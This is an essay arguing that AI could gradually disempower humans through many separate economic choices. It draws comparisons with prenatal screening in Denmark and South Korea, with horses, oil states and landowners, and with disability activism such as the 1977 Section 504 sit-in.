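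Whether humans could lose standing to AI depends partly on what people think makes a human life worth respecting. Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* rejects the idea that human intelligence amounts to performing tasks, which mindless tools can also do. A society that shared this view would have no reason to respect people less because AI outperformed them, though its finance ministry might still see less reason to pay for universities.

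### When scarcity helps

South Korea offers little support for the idea that such losses always correct themselves because the missing people become more valued as they grow scarce. Its sex ratio at birth recovered too early for scarcity to be the main cause.

Scarcity is even less likely to help if a substitute exists. Suppose young people train as accountants only if they expect to earn at least $55,000 a year. Without a substitute, a shortage of accountants might raise pay from $60,000 to $80,000, and more people would train until the shortage ended. But if AI can do the same work for $40,000, firms have no reason to pay a person more than that, however few accountants are left. Nobody trains, and the profession disappears. Some jobs would survive if the law required a human accountant to approve every audit, or if customers insisted on dealing with a person.

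Political support for AI may also grow as people adopt it. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers at AI companies, suppliers and service firms whose livelihoods depend on AI's further expansion. South Korea had no comparable group that gained from a continuing shortage of girls. But Jedlička finds it equally plausible that people who have lost jobs or autonomy will form an opposing movement. Mowshowitz expects people to keep granting AI more power in "a vicious cycle". The outcome depends partly on whether those who lose from AI organise before those who gain from it become too powerful.

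### Was there really no single decision?

The phrase "without any single decision" is only partly accurate for Denmark, where births halved soon after the 2004 guideline. The health authority could probably have prevented that fall by not making the offer, though no single woman could have.

If one company stopped developing AI, the others would probably continue, so none of them has the Danish authority's power over the outcome. But Jedlička points out that only a handful of corporations control leading AI research, with the support of investors and government agencies. Their early choices can also be hard to undo. He compares them to the choice of railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which the British parliament settled by law in 1846 after a long dispute between companies. Once a country has built its tracks, trains and stations to one standard, changing it is extremely expensive.

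Some developers have also stated something like an aim for the combined result of many separate choices. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines the technology it wants to build as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't aim to disempower anyone, and it promises to benefit all of humanity, but a company that sets out to make most human work replaceable can't call widespread replacement a surprise. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Denmark's officials had stopped aiming for prevention by the time births fell most steeply, so in this respect some AI developers are closer to intending the result than the officials were.

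Many philosophers think intending a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it. Even so, people who foresee a serious harm and can reduce it have a duty to consider doing so. Under Iris Marion Young's rule, health ministries, AI companies and the governments that regulate them bear much more of this responsibility than a pregnant woman or a clerk who uses a chatbot to finish a report.

The most promising way to prevent such an outcome is therefore to change the options people face. South Korea's law against revealing the sex of a fetus was meant to stop parents from choosing sons, but its results were doubtful. Pensions and city life gave parents less reason to make that choice. A comparable policy for AI would change what firms and governments gain from replacing people, for example through taxes or a legal requirement for human approval.

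AI developers and governments have rivals, a serious obstacle that Denmark did not face. Its health authority had no competitors, and a more cautious offer would not have moved Danish pregnancies to another country. *ARCHES* therefore calls for mechanisms that coordinate many parties and keep humans economically relevant. Duvenaud also places much of his hope in coordination, but warns that a global authority strong enough to enforce it could lock the world into a bad outcome.

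### Horses, oil states and landowners

Writers on AI more often use other comparisons. Future of Life Institute's *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, a podcast episode with the writer Calum Chace, alludes to the horses that engines replaced. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reports that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million in 1924. He observes that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

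The comparison with horses, unlike the one with prenatal selection, explains how workers can become unemployable at any wage they could live on. Economists often reply to fears about AI that people will still have a comparative advantage, meaning that they can do useful work in the tasks where AI's lead over them is smallest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh the benefit. He says few firms would want to hire a 12-year-old, even for a dollar an hour.

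But horses never voted, owned shares or went on strike, so their fate shows what might happen to workers whose only power was their usefulness. A group can also shrink while many of its remaining members live better. Far fewer horses live in Britain now than in 1901, but many of them are companions with much easier lives than a cab horse had.

States that depend on oil revenue are a better model of lost political influence. Duvenaud's closest present-day example is Saudi Arabia, where many relatives of the royal family hold comfortable posts but have little freedom to dissent. He also cites Prussia as a state that came to need its people more. By one account, it began to educate its population in the eighteenth century because armies with muskets needed many capable soldiers.

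Political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did hinder moves towards democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over much of the income that foreign companies had kept.

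Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Several Gulf states rely on foreign workers who have few rights, and plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. Duvenaud says life "can only get so bad when you're needed", but slavery shows that it can still get extremely bad. Work gives people influence mainly when they are free to withhold it. AI could make the threat to stop working ineffective, even where people still have some useful work to do.

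Duvenaud's example of the English landowners fits the case where people who start with wealth and power gradually lose relative influence. They owned the land, knew the politicians and could see the factories being built, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to others. A defender of AI could fairly reply that this loss need not be a disaster, since landowners mostly stayed comfortable and nearly everyone else gained. But the new industrialists belonged to the same society as the landowners and lived under the same laws, which made it easier for both to keep their property and rights.

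None of these comparisons explains well how millions of well-meant choices add up. Oil usually reaches a government through a few contracts, and horse owners had no reason to worry about what horses in general were losing. Prenatal selection is the better model of how a society might become disempowered, though the oil states better show how its institutions might behave afterward.

### Disability as a warning to others

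Disability scholars have reason to distrust comparisons like this. In *Narrative Prosthesis* (2000), David Mitchell and Sharon Snyder argued that writers constantly use disabled characters to make a point about something else and show little interest in disabled lives. A warning that what is happening to people with Down syndrome might happen to everyone else does the same if it treats their situation as important only for that reason.

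Such warnings also tend to rest on poor information. Shew (2024), in *Disability Concerns for Our Collective Futures*, says that existing information about disabled people is ableist, or biased against them, and comes from non-disabled writers. She is describing the training data of language models, which repeat the bias, but her point applies equally to authors looking for an example.

Krook writes that people who rely on AI for their decisions "will become lesser". But many disabled people live under guardianship or need daily help with decisions, and for them this is ordinary life. His warning is most persuasive to readers who already find dependence degrading, the attitude that Kaposy blames for many terminations.

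Another objection is that talk of machines replacing humanity draws attention away from present injustice. Quinn (2026) makes this objection in *Disabling Intelligences*, an essay on Williams's book, which Quinn praises for cutting through both the hype and the doom about AI. In Quinn's account, AI systems already discriminate and devalue human labour.

The best reply is to treat disabled people as experts in the comparison and ask what has protected them. Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate Artificial Intelligence Effectively, We Need to Confront Ableism* argues that they are unusually well placed to explain "the difference between being human and being seen as human". Many have had to defend their rights before officials who saw them mainly as a cost. If AI made most people's work unnecessary, others would need that knowledge. Asking disabled people about their experience also directs attention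 to the discrimination they face now.

Their history contains at least one encouraging example. In April 1977 about 150 disabled activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks. They wanted the government to sign rules under Section 504, a law that banned discrimination in federally funded programmes. Few of them could have hurt the economy by refusing to work. They won through persistence, publicity and help from allies, including the Black Panther Party, which brought them hot meals. They also faced an elected government that other people could embarrass, and officials would have had to carry out any eviction in front of cameras.
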